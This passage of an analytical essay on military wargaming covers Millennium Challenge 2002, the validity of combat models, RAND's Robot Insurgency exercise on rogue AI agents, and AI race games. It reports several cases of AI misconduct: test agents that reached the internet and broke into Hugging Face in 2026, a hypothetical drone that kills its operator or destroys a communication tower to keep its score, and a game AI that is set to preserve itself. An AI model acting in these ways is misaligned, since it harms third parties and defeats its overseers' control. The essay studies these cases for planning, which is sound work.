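- They refused to let Red use chemical weapons when Blue invaded.
- When Blue couldn't gather enough forces to take four defended islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them.

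He concluded that the outcome was predetermined from at least 31 July, and that nobody could use the experiment to support Blue's new concepts.

#### The organisers' defence

General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a press briefing on 17 September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). He confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet but said two technical problems had helped Red. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in peacetime shipping lanes, and the simulation moved Blue's simulated ships to the same positions, within sight of the shore. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because these kept attacking civilian traffic.

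Kernan said that Red was restricted because the experiment used live forces. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a war, Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed elsewhere, but in the experiment it could do neither. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand, but accepted that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from the point of view of Red's commander.

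His explanation gives good reasons for restoring the ships, since sending thousands of people home after the first battle would have been wasteful. It also makes the sinking less useful as a forecast, because a real fleet would normally have stayed further out with its defences working. But Blue's later success still doesn't show that Rapid Decisive Operations would defeat an enemy who was trying to win, because by then controllers were moving Red's forces to suit a timetable.

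Some findings didn't depend on who won, such as whether a communications system worked. Kernan praised one that let a commander on an aircraft stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. He was more cautious about using military and other pressure to change an enemy's behaviour, a central part of the concept, and said it needed more work. He also said he would rather test concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and run the same situation again. If they had done that here, Red could have fought freely in the simulation while the live troops practised their landings separately.

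### The base of sand

Neither the naval expert nor the control team could check their estimates of ship losses against a real battle. Most combat models have the same problem, and insiders have complained about it for decades. Davis and Blumenthal wrote *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) for the Pentagon after a workshop of senior scientists who had built and used such models. In it, they criticized the Pentagon for being too impressed by faster computers and better displays, and too little interested in whether the models were right.

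One study of combat models found that organisations spent a lot on listing the enemy's units but little on collecting evidence about how combat works. Some would accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster. Detailed models often predicted far higher losses than any real war had produced. Simpler models gave each division a score, and nobody had documented where the current scores came from.

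These faults affected officers and policymakers. In several wargames, officers wrongly concluded that an attack would fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little weight to surprise and fast manoeuvre. Major exercises limited Soviet units to speeds that Western officers considered reasonable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could defend its front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45.

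Past battles offer limited help in deciding who wins a game. Davis and Blumenthal note that the raw ratio of forces has not predicted who wins battles. The results make more sense after analysts adjust for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. But some of those values may be unknown until the battle is over, so a model can explain an old battle well and still be little use for predicting the next one. They therefore prefer the term "evaluation" to "validation", because "validation" suggests more certainty than any combat model can offer.

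#### What has changed since 1991

Davis and Blumenthal wanted the Pentagon to create an Office of Military Science, which would pay for historical research and publish comparisons between models. They returned to the subject with Gaver in *Combat Modeling Issues*, when the Pentagon was designing a new generation of models. The three complain that people were still arguing over labels such as "Lanchester models" instead of examining what the models represented.

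In 2017, the Dupuy Institute, which has its own historical approach to promote, claimed that the problem remained and that no US combat model had proved able to reproduce real battles. Three analysts from US Army modelling centres published an article in 2018 that was partly a rebuttal, as the institute's *Engaging the Phalanx* acknowledges.

There has been more progress on how people adjudicate wargames. The U.S. Naval War College held a research forum on improving adjudication in February 2022. The adjudication tables its specialists agree on make games more consistent, but the specialists can all share the same wrong assumption. In January 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Pentagon leaders still admit to "unsound adjudication methods" in their wargames.

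### When the weapon is software

Machine opponents make these problems harder, partly because their behaviour can change overnight. A tank built in 1985 had much the same gun in 1995, so ten years of tests helped to describe it. A software update can alter which targets a drone recognises, when it fires and how it behaves under jamming, without any visible change to the drone.

Suppose an update makes Red's drones 20% better at finding targets but more careful about identifying them, so that they fire at 30% fewer of those they find. Red's engineers might reasonably call both changes improvements, but the drones' effectiveness falls from 0.01 to 0.0084, and Blue wins the earlier battle.

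Testing every version properly would take a long time. To measure a drone's effectiveness to within 11%, the margin that decides the winner in that battle, testers would need to record about 300 kills, assuming the kills are independent. At 0.01 kills a minute, that would take one drone 500 hours of simulated combat, or a hundred drones five hours. If the next update changes how the drones choose targets, the old results may no longer apply.

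Secrecy also keeps designers from getting some of the data they need. Those without access to the X-62A's classified score against a crewed F-16 have to assume one, and those with access still have no such score for a Chinese aircraft. Designers sometimes have to guess how many weapons will exist as well as how good they are. Van Riper reports that in Millennium Challenge, Blue fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 of a planned new missile had arrived a year early. He warned readers not to draw any conclusions from Blue's success against ballistic missiles.

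Small errors in estimates also compound. If designers set a drone's chances of finding a target, deciding to fire and hitting it each 10% too high, they overestimate its effectiveness by 33%. A drone with a true effectiveness of 0.0075 will be modeled as having about 0.01, and the model will predict the wrong winner.

Compton and colleagues describe a similar danger in simulations that give every ship and aircraft its own behaviour. Designers have to program how each enemy platform will react to almost any American move, and the errors accumulate over thousands of platforms and several days of fighting. Players may then learn to beat the program and change real war plans accordingly. If the real enemy is autonomous, the designers are still guessing how it behaves unless they have obtained its code, so the fact that both are software is not a reason to trust the simulation more.

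One safeguard is to calculate, before anyone plays, the value at which the winner changes, such as 0.0089. The control team can then ask engineers whether their tests rule out values on the other side of that threshold, and which version of the software they tested.

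## Gaming an attack by AI agents that nobody controls

A control team has much less to go on when it rules on an attack by AI agents that nobody controls than when it rules on one by Chinese drones. For the drones, it can ask engineers how well they shoot and China specialists what Beijing wants. RAND wrote an exercise about uncontrolled AI agents, Robot Insurgency, and ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what the players recommended and what they wished they had.

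### Two hours as the president's advisers

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's Day After series on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat it with different people. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

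RAND started the series because it expects the US government to set much of its AGI policy during crises instead of beforehand. In another exercise, Two Moonshots, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. In Robot Insurgency, no rival government is behind the crisis, but the players don't know that at first.

In the first move, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

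The second move takes place about a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have begun to take control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players discuss what to do now and look back at their earlier advice. Some groups in the series also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

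Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the level of principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run had worked in government, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The exercise therefore shows at least as much about how people who study AI policy would handle such a crisis as about how a real committee would.

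### China as enemy or partner

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

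The players thought the government could not combine these responses, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If a committee is 60% sure that China is guilty and mobilises, there is a 40% chance that it is confronting a country whose help it may need. All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, and players in every group wanted the government to invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

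Without evidence, players may fall back on what they already fear. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found a similar pattern in Two Moonshots. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players could easily divide the same way in the first move of Robot Insurgency.

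The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" options, measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Such measures can still do harm. If officials isolate the wrong data centre, they may cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The players knew their emergency measures would affect the economy and asked for estimates of the effects, but nobody could provide them.

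### Which machines to switch off

All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which vehicles, robots and control systems were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which doesn't identify the equipment to shut down first.

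Private companies make and run most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad, so officials would need help from firms outside the United States. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because a stop command might not work if the software was compromised. Two groups that discussed such switches raised concerns about security and civil rights. A remote switch would also attract attackers, since anyone who gained control of it could stop every ambulance or delivery truck that had one.

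In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe a possible attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while autonomous vehicles block the roads. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised robots over general ones, and banning especially risky combinations of abilities. For example, a hijacked warehouse robot that can't climb stairs can't attack anyone on the second floor. But Vermeer and colleagues see few, if any, comprehensive restrictions of this kind that wouldn't hurt American competitiveness.

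The players wanted many other things in place before a crisis:

- a way to talk to China about a rogue AI, which all four groups asked for;
- backups for critical infrastructure;
- rules of engagement for an opponent that lives mainly in computer networks;
- ways to attack the agents, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

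In one group, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network that the government would use to organise its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

All four groups could have agreed by chance. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular point, four in a row would still do so one time in 16. RAND also prompted some of the agreement. The players discussed options presented by their fictional staffs, and in the scenario the government was already considering shutting down digital systems, so it is unsurprising that they discussed shutdowns. Only one group raised the worry about telecommunications, but it may be more useful because it concerns a problem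 that could defeat several of the other plans.

### An opponent that follows a script

An expert briefs the players on the crisis before each move and answers their questions. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. RAND wrote the AI agents' actions in advance, so nobody plays the agents, and the players' recommendations don't affect what the agents do.

Suppose one group isolates every suspect data centre on the first day, and another spends the week preparing for war with China. Both then hear that the agents have spread worldwide, so the first group can't find out whether its plan would have slowed the agents, or the second how much time it lost. The exercise can therefore show how people deliberate, but not whether any response would work.

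This suits RAND's purpose, which was to find out what information, tools and plans officials would ask for, but the answers are not evidence about AI. Many players said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI because it had already spread so far. That was a sensible reaction to the script, in which RAND had decided how far the AI would spread. It isn't evidence that a real outbreak would be unstoppable, just as the 26 deaths aren't evidence of how many people a real outbreak would kill.

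A simple rule for how the agents spread would make the players' decisions matter. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running, each starts one more copy every day, and defenders then remove a fixed share of all copies. The outcome after a week depends on both rates:

| New copies started by each copy per day | Share removed each day | Copies after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | About 3,600 |
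| 1 | 60% | About 210 |
| 3 | 60% | About 27,000 |

In the first two rows, the defenders win if they remove more than half the copies every day. If each copy starts three more, they have to remove more than three quarters. Nobody knows how fast a real agent would copy itself, so a control team would have to invent the rate, as designers do with the effectiveness of an untested drone. But players could learn which plans work across a wide range of rates, and the control team could tell them how fast a shutdown would have to be.

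The agents' silence also limits the exercise. The players wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate, but they had no way to try a threat or an offer. RAND left the AI's goal unknown instead of inventing one. This reflects the uncertainty, but players who wanted to bargain could learn only that this script doesn't allow it.

RAND plans to run the scenario again with more carefully prepared options. For example, some players might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these groups with the original ones could show whether faster attribution leads to calmer decisions. To find out whether better-protected infrastructure survives the attack, RAND would also need a person or software to attack it.

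### When a person plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, which published a forecast of rapid AI progress called *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop game in which someone plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking that role. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the US president and one who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and Adler's AI became more capable as the game went on.

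Dice rolls at the start determined the AI's values. Adler's AI was not evil, but it was meant to preserve itself if it had to choose between that and doing what was right for humanity.

The dice make it harder for the designers to build every game around the goal they consider most likely. A single game still shows only one possibility. If six sets of values were equally likely, seeing all six would take about 15 games on average. The AI's real values might also be missing from the list.

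A person playing the AI can wait, lie, make offers, and change plans when the president does something unexpected. This fixes the main weakness of Robot Insurgency but introduces a new one, because somebody has to decide whether the AI's moves succeed. If the player says the AI has persuaded a general to disobey orders, no table gives the odds that a superhuman persuader would succeed. A facilitator who expects AI to be extremely persuasive will produce very different games from one who doesn't.

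According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project would also like to put a version online that millions of people could play, where language models could take the other roles. That could produce many more games, but the models' own tendencies would affect how they play, as they did in the simulated nuclear crises.

In Intelligence Rising, another well-known game about advanced AI, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build the most powerful AI, and nobody plays the AI itself. The *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, describes the game as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. Teams commit to their actions simultaneously, and the facilitator then decides the results, which can include how safe an advanced AI turns out to be.

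*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It concludes that good outcomes almost always require coordination between companies or countries with strong incentives to compete. That may well be true in the real world, but a facilitator who thinks racing makes AI dangerous is likely to rule that an AI built in a race is unsafe, and coordination will then look necessary whatever the players do.

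Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and that they differed somewhat in how they decided on an AI's safety. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

Intelligence Rising is still useful for studying how an uncontrolled AI might come about. Companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, and teams frequently stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Players made these choices themselves, although the rules made some options more attractive than others. Robot Insurgency starts after such choices have been made, when the agents are already out of control.

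### Can designers play something smarter than themselves?

Adler recognized that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than any of his. Two older arguments suggest that better players or more preparation can't completely solve this problem.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for American officials in the 1960s, remarked that nobody can make a list of the things that would never occur to them. A game's designer can script attacks with hijacked cars, drones and water pumps, but can't script an attack they haven't imagined. Games against human enemies have the same limit, as the kamikaze attacks showed.

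Other people can help with Schelling's problem, because what never occurs to one person may be obvious to another. RAND recruited players from many parts of government for roughly this reason. But RAND had already written the attack, so the players could invent only responses. A separate group of hackers, engineers and robot mechanics, given a day to plan the agents' moves, would probably think of attacks the designers had missed.

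Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, found a harder problem when he tried to write about minds far more capable than his own. Anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. Similarly, designers would need to be about as capable as a more capable AI to predict exactly what it would do. Adding people might not help, since a hundred weak chess players discussing a position can still miss what a grandmaster sees.

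Vinge's argument is about predicting exact moves, which a planner often doesn't need to do. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing which moves he will play, and that a grandmaster with only a king left will not checkmate anyone. Ability matters less when an opponent lacks the resources to use it.

AI agents have resource limits that a control team can apply without knowing what the agents will try. The agents run on computer chips that need electricity, and they reach other machines through network connections. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes more than two hours, however capable the model is. A hijacked drone that flies at 15 metres a second with ten minutes of battery life can travel at most nine kilometres.

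Agents trying to make money, win an election or pass a test would all need computing power, and would probably try to keep it. Players can therefore plan to protect chips and electricity, or to cut the agents off from them, without knowing the agents' goal.

A game can test defences against an opponent its designers can't fully imagine by starting after the intruder has got in. The control team might tell a city's water company that it can't trust any of its computers for three days, and ask the staff to keep the water running. The staff may discover that two pumps have no manual controls, or that only one person on each shift has ever used the manual controls. The result is useful whether the intruder is a teenager, a foreign army or a superintelligence, because nobody had to guess how it got in.

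The method works badly for defences that depend on recognising the attack. A program that looks for suspicious network traffic may catch everything the control team thinks of and miss what a better attacker does. A win for the defenders also means little if the designers have mistaken a software barrier for a physical limit. The assumption that the agents can't reach the internet is safe if the machine has no connection, but it might be wrong if there is a connection and only software blocks it.

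A game in which a human plays the AI is therefore more informative when the AI wins. If Adler, with no superhuman abilities, could beat a defence under strict and realistic adjudication, a more capable AI probably could too. If he failed, a more capable AI might still succeed, so planners can use such games to reject weak defences but not to certify strong ones. The same is true of the attackers that researchers trained against KataGo.

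Tests on a practice network like the UK AI Security Institute's could replace some of the facilitator's guesses in a game like Robot Insurgency, such as how long a particular kind of agent takes to spread from one machine to the next, but they couldn't show how a president would react.

### July 2026

About nine months after RAND published its findings, AI agents attacked a company without being told to. They were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

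OpenAI gives most of the dates in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the test begin to reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
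| 20 July | OpenAI connects them with the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly |

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both numbers are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the very long records, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

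RAND's exercise predicted the difficulty of attribution quite well. Its players waited about a week for their answer, and OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week after the event. For three days after the disclosure, OpenAI responded only as a customer that might have been harmed.

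The players had also asked for ways to find out who owned an attacking agent and whether the attack was an accident. Both questions arose in the Hugging Face break-in. The company recognised the attacker as an autonomous AI agent from the start but didn't know whose it was, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

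RAND's players had to decide whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, so learning that AI agents had carried out the attack answered the question. In July, knowing that an AI had done it still left open whether a criminal, a government or nobody had sent it. A future version of the exercise could tell players that the attacker is an AI and have them decide how to act before they learn who, if anyone, sent it.

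Players had expected the government to need help from AI companies, since most of the experts work there. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection themselves by comparing what each had found. They could do so because OpenAI investigated its own alert and told Hugging Face what it had learned. Another company might have kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, or never have known because its monitoring was poorer. Robot Insurgency gives the players a confirmed answer, so they never have to decide whether to believe a company's denial.

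The biggest difference is that the agents in July had an owner that could stop them once it found out. They were out of control for a time but did not become the self-sustaining population of RAND's second move. Nobody died, and the agents took over no vehicles or factories. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how likely RAND's larger disaster is, but it makes the opening of the scenario easier to believe.

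A complete shutdown took time even though the models had an owner. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of experimental models involved, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was looking for its own software on systems it ran, while RAND's players would have had to find unfamiliar software on other people's machines. The players' doubts about a selective shutdown therefore seem justified.

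The number of agents is also a reason to change games in which one person plays the AI. About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not join the attack, and those that did joined at different times. One player can represent a unified enemy, but can't easily represent a crowd in which some members attack and others keep working. Several AI players with separate instructions, who can communicate but don't have to agree, would represent such a crowd better. Blue might then find that stopping the most active agents ends the attack, or that others take their place.

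RAND also made the United States the victim of agents whose origin was unknown. The July incident suggests a version with the roles reversed, where agents from an American company damage a power grid in China. Chinese leaders would trace the attack to American computers, and Washington would tell them that nobody had ordered it. American players would have to decide how much of the company's records to show them, and how quickly. All four groups wanted a channel to Beijing so they could get help against a rogue AI, but here they would have to use it to give an explanation that Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt.

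## From a game result to a war plan

Robot Insurgency gave RAND a list of things officials wished they had in a crisis. The sponsor of a military game, the office that requests and usually funds it, often wants something more definite. Appleget, Kline and Burks call games "analytic" if they produce findings and recommendations for a sponsor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says in *Defense Analysis* (2023) that the team that runs a Pentagon game sends the sponsor a report, and the sponsor can use the results as it sees fit.

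Caveats can disappear at every stage. Suppose a command plays six games of a plan against a Red force of autonomous drones. Blue wins four and loses one, and the control team abandons the sixth after a software fault puts a Red unit in the wrong place. The record might shrink like this:

| Stage | What readers learn | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Game records | Six games, with all the orders, rulings and settings for Red | Nothing |
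| Report | Blue won four of five completed games | How the sixth game was going when it stopped |
| Briefing | Blue won four games out of four | The defeat, which the staff blamed on a player's mistake, and the guesses behind Red's hit rates |
| War plan | Wargaming supports this course of action | The number of games, and the fact that Red was a guess |

Each cut can seem reasonable to the person making it. Rubel calls faults such as a misplaced unit "game artifacts" and says that controllers shouldn't pass them off as the fog of war. The team may therefore be right to discard the sixth game. But if the staff look for faults only in games that Blue is losing, every correction will favour Blue. The fifth game should have stayed in, because commanders make mistakes in real wars too.

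Some accounts of a game's result never go through a report. Officials told GAO that outside research centres can take a long time to write their reports, and by then the participants have gone home with their own impressions. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, Gordon quotes Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security as saying that different participants take different lessons from a game.

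### What four wins are worth

If the games are independent and Blue has a chance *p* of losing each one, the chance of four straight wins is (1 − *p*)⁴. A plan that loses 53% of the time would therefore still win all four games about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, four wins can't rule out that the plan loses more often than it wins.

| Wins without a defeat | Highest chance of defeat not ruled out at 95% confidence |
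|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Blue needs 59 straight wins to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of losing below 5%, or 93 games if it loses one of them. If each game lasted two weeks, the length of the Air Force's GE 26, 59 games would take more than two years.

These figures are upper limits on the chance of defeat, not best guesses, and a plan with four wins may be excellent. But the limit rises quickly when the missing games are counted. It is 66% with one defeat in five games, and 73% if the abandoned game would also have been a defeat.

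Games with the same players aren't fully independent. If Blue's commander has one good idea and the same Red team falls for it four times, the four wins provide little more evidence than one would.

Planners also compare several courses of action and keep the one that does best. Suppose they test ten plans in four games each, and every plan has an even chance of winning each game. There is a 48% chance that at least one plan will win all four of its games by luck. The staff should therefore test the winning plan in new games and judge it only by those.

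### Thousands of runs of a wrong model

A computer can play 59 games in an afternoon, which solves only the part of the problem that comes from luck, called sampling error. More runs don't correct a simulator that gives the wrong chance of winning, just as they don't correct a language model that misplays Red.

Suppose Blue would really win 50% of the time, but the simulator is too generous and gives it an 80% chance:

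| Runs | A typical result | 95% confidence interval for Blue's chance of winning | Includes the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 wins | 19% to 99% | Yes |
| 100 | 80 wins | 71% to 87% | No |
| 10,000 | 8,000 wins | 79% to 81% | No |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut it to a tenth. The model's error stays at 30 percentage points however many runs there are. After four runs, the staff can see that their estimate is very uncertain, but after 10,000 they have a precise estimate that is wrong, and a statistical test would reject the true value.

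Running several different models can help, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since the models may all rely on the same intelligence estimate.

Rubel describes John Hanley's scale of the kinds of uncertainty planners face. Some uncertainties have known odds, such as the chance that a submarine is in a particular stretch of sea, and repeated runs handle these well. Others depend on what an opponent freely chooses, or on parts of the problem that nobody understands well enough to define. In a simulator with a fixed Red program, both are fixed in advance. A thousand wins against that program don't measure how exploitable the plan is, because a different opponent might find a much better reply.

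League and Dawson judge that most games described as analytic have not adequately measured statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or included enough control games. They don't give a count, and they blame limited resources rather than carelessness. They also say that games push players towards action more strongly than reality does. For the drone plan, a control game would use the same scenario with the old plan. Without one, the staff can't tell whether Blue won because of the new plan or because the scenario was easy.

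### Sponsors, bosses and senior players

A game's result can favour what the sponsor wanted even if nobody falsifies it. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, warns game directors about interference from their own superiors, senior players and sponsors. In one major game he watched, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overrode the director and changed the design halfway through, so the analysts couldn't connect what they learned before the change with what they learned after it. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it.

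Sometimes the director needs more contact with the sponsor. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what their boss's top objective was and saw no need for a meeting. He insisted on one, and the sponsor contradicted the staff. Without that meeting, the game would have been designed around the wrong objective.

Downes-Martin lists three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people involved thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected others to reproduce their experiments exactly. A wargame about an expensive weapon can easily meet all three. His examples of interference come from his own career, so they don't show how common it is.

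Other officials told GAO of similar concerns. They said that some of the Pentagon's internal teams might avoid results that embarrass their sponsors, and that contractors have a financial reason to please sponsors. One command began to suspect that an aerospace contractor was using a game to promote systems it also sold. The same conflict of interest could arise if a company supplies both a drone and the software that plays the enemy drones. Officials told GAO that they prefer government-developed software, partly because they can see how it works.

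A game can also achieve its purpose without testing anything. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided a game can realistically meet them. They accept that winning support for a doctrine may sometimes be one of those objectives. A game could then be healthy even if the doctrine would fail in a war. They warn of harmful side effects and want sponsors to state their objectives. A planner who uses the result years later needs to know whether the game was meant to test the doctrine or win support for it.

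### The GAO review and what followed

GAO's review covered more than 50 organisations. The Pentagon had a central repository for information about its games, but most organisations didn't have to contribute to it. Several of the services' wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others thought nobody maintained it any more.

Incomplete records matter most when they leave out the failures. Suppose 20 offices each play one game of the same plan, and Blue wins ten. If the offices report all ten wins but only two of the losses, a planner who searches the repository will find a win rate of 83% instead of 50%.

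GAO also found that several organisations had trouble finding qualified people to play Red. The Naval War College could meet only about 40% of the demand for its games. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which are responsible for war plans, said they lacked the resources for the games they needed.

The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed three, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for training or qualifying their wargamers. The other seven were still open when last updated, in most cases in December 2025. They include every recommendation about sharing information on games or checking the organisations that run them. GAO did not ask the Pentagon to compare game results with later tests or events, so carrying out all ten recommendations still wouldn't show how often the games are right.

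### The rogue drone of 2023

At a 2023 conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the drone attacked the operator for getting in its way. He said that after "we trained the system" not to do that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

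The Royal Aeronautical Society published a summary of the conference, and extracts spread on Twitter. Several prominent outlets reported the story before the Air Force denied it, according to Al Arabiya English's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023). On 2 June, the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

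Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, but found no evidence for the original story (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). The reports did not name a simulator or give a date or number of runs. Many readers still had reason to believe the story, because a senior officer had apparently described a test in the first person, including a second round of training.

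A simple scoring example shows why the story was plausible but wasn't evidence. If there are ten missile sites worth ten points each and the operator forbids three strikes, a drone that obeys scores 70, and one that first kills the operator scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, which makes obeying the better choice. But if destroying the tower carries no penalty, a drone that does that instead scores 100 again. The drone's best choice follows from made-up numbers. A real test would have shown whether a program could find this strategy by itself in a simulator that let it fire at the tower.

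Engineers could reasonably take the story as a reason to check their own scoring rules. But a wargame designer who used it to set how often Red's drones attack their operators would be relying on an event that no one has shown happened.

### The case that games were never forecasts

Many professional wargamers would say they don't make the claim that these statistics undermine. The officials GAO interviewed said that games aren't predictive, can't be used to determine how many weapons to buy, and should never be the basis for a major decision when only one has been played. Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that a successful game makes its players better able to make real decisions. Compton and colleagues care most about the players' discussions of what to do when a carrier sinks or a plan fails. A commander may need only one game to notice that nobody is protecting the tankers.

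Rubel makes the argument more carefully, accepting that useful knowledge must be predictive in the sense that it helps people see which actions could lead to which results. But he thinks war involves too much chance for a game to forecast the outcome. In his terms, a game can indicate that Red's missiles might reach the tankers, but can't establish that Blue will lose 12 of them.

His examples support his argument. One game showed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an airborne assault early in the scenario. In another, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally. Anyone could check the first finding against budgets and the second against the rules on federal help, without trusting the game.

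The argument is less convincing as a description of how armed forces use results. GAO quotes a 2021 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that says wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". Investing in a weapon that will arrive in ten years depends on a forecast of what will be useful then.

The Marine Corps has already made decisions of this kind. In 2020, it announced Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan to cut some types of unit and reduce its total personnel. It later said that it based its decisions about what to buy and what to give up on wargames, exercises, experiments and other analysis. The officials recommended such a combination of methods to GAO. But the Corps was still betting that it wouldn't need the units it cut, and GAO's account doesn't show how much it relied on the games. The press report that the US Air Force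 would be unable to repel an invasion of Taiwan in 2035 was more clearly a forecast, and it was based on a single game with two Blue teams.

A result can be called an insight and still be false. Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" and that people have little incentive to criticise a game after investing heavily in it. The claim that games improve decisions can also be tested. Researchers could randomly assign officers to play a game or study the same material, then compare how the two groups handle a new problem. About five years after the Pentagon's 2015 push to revive wargaming, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks said nobody yet knew whether the department's games were working.

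### Safer ways to use a result

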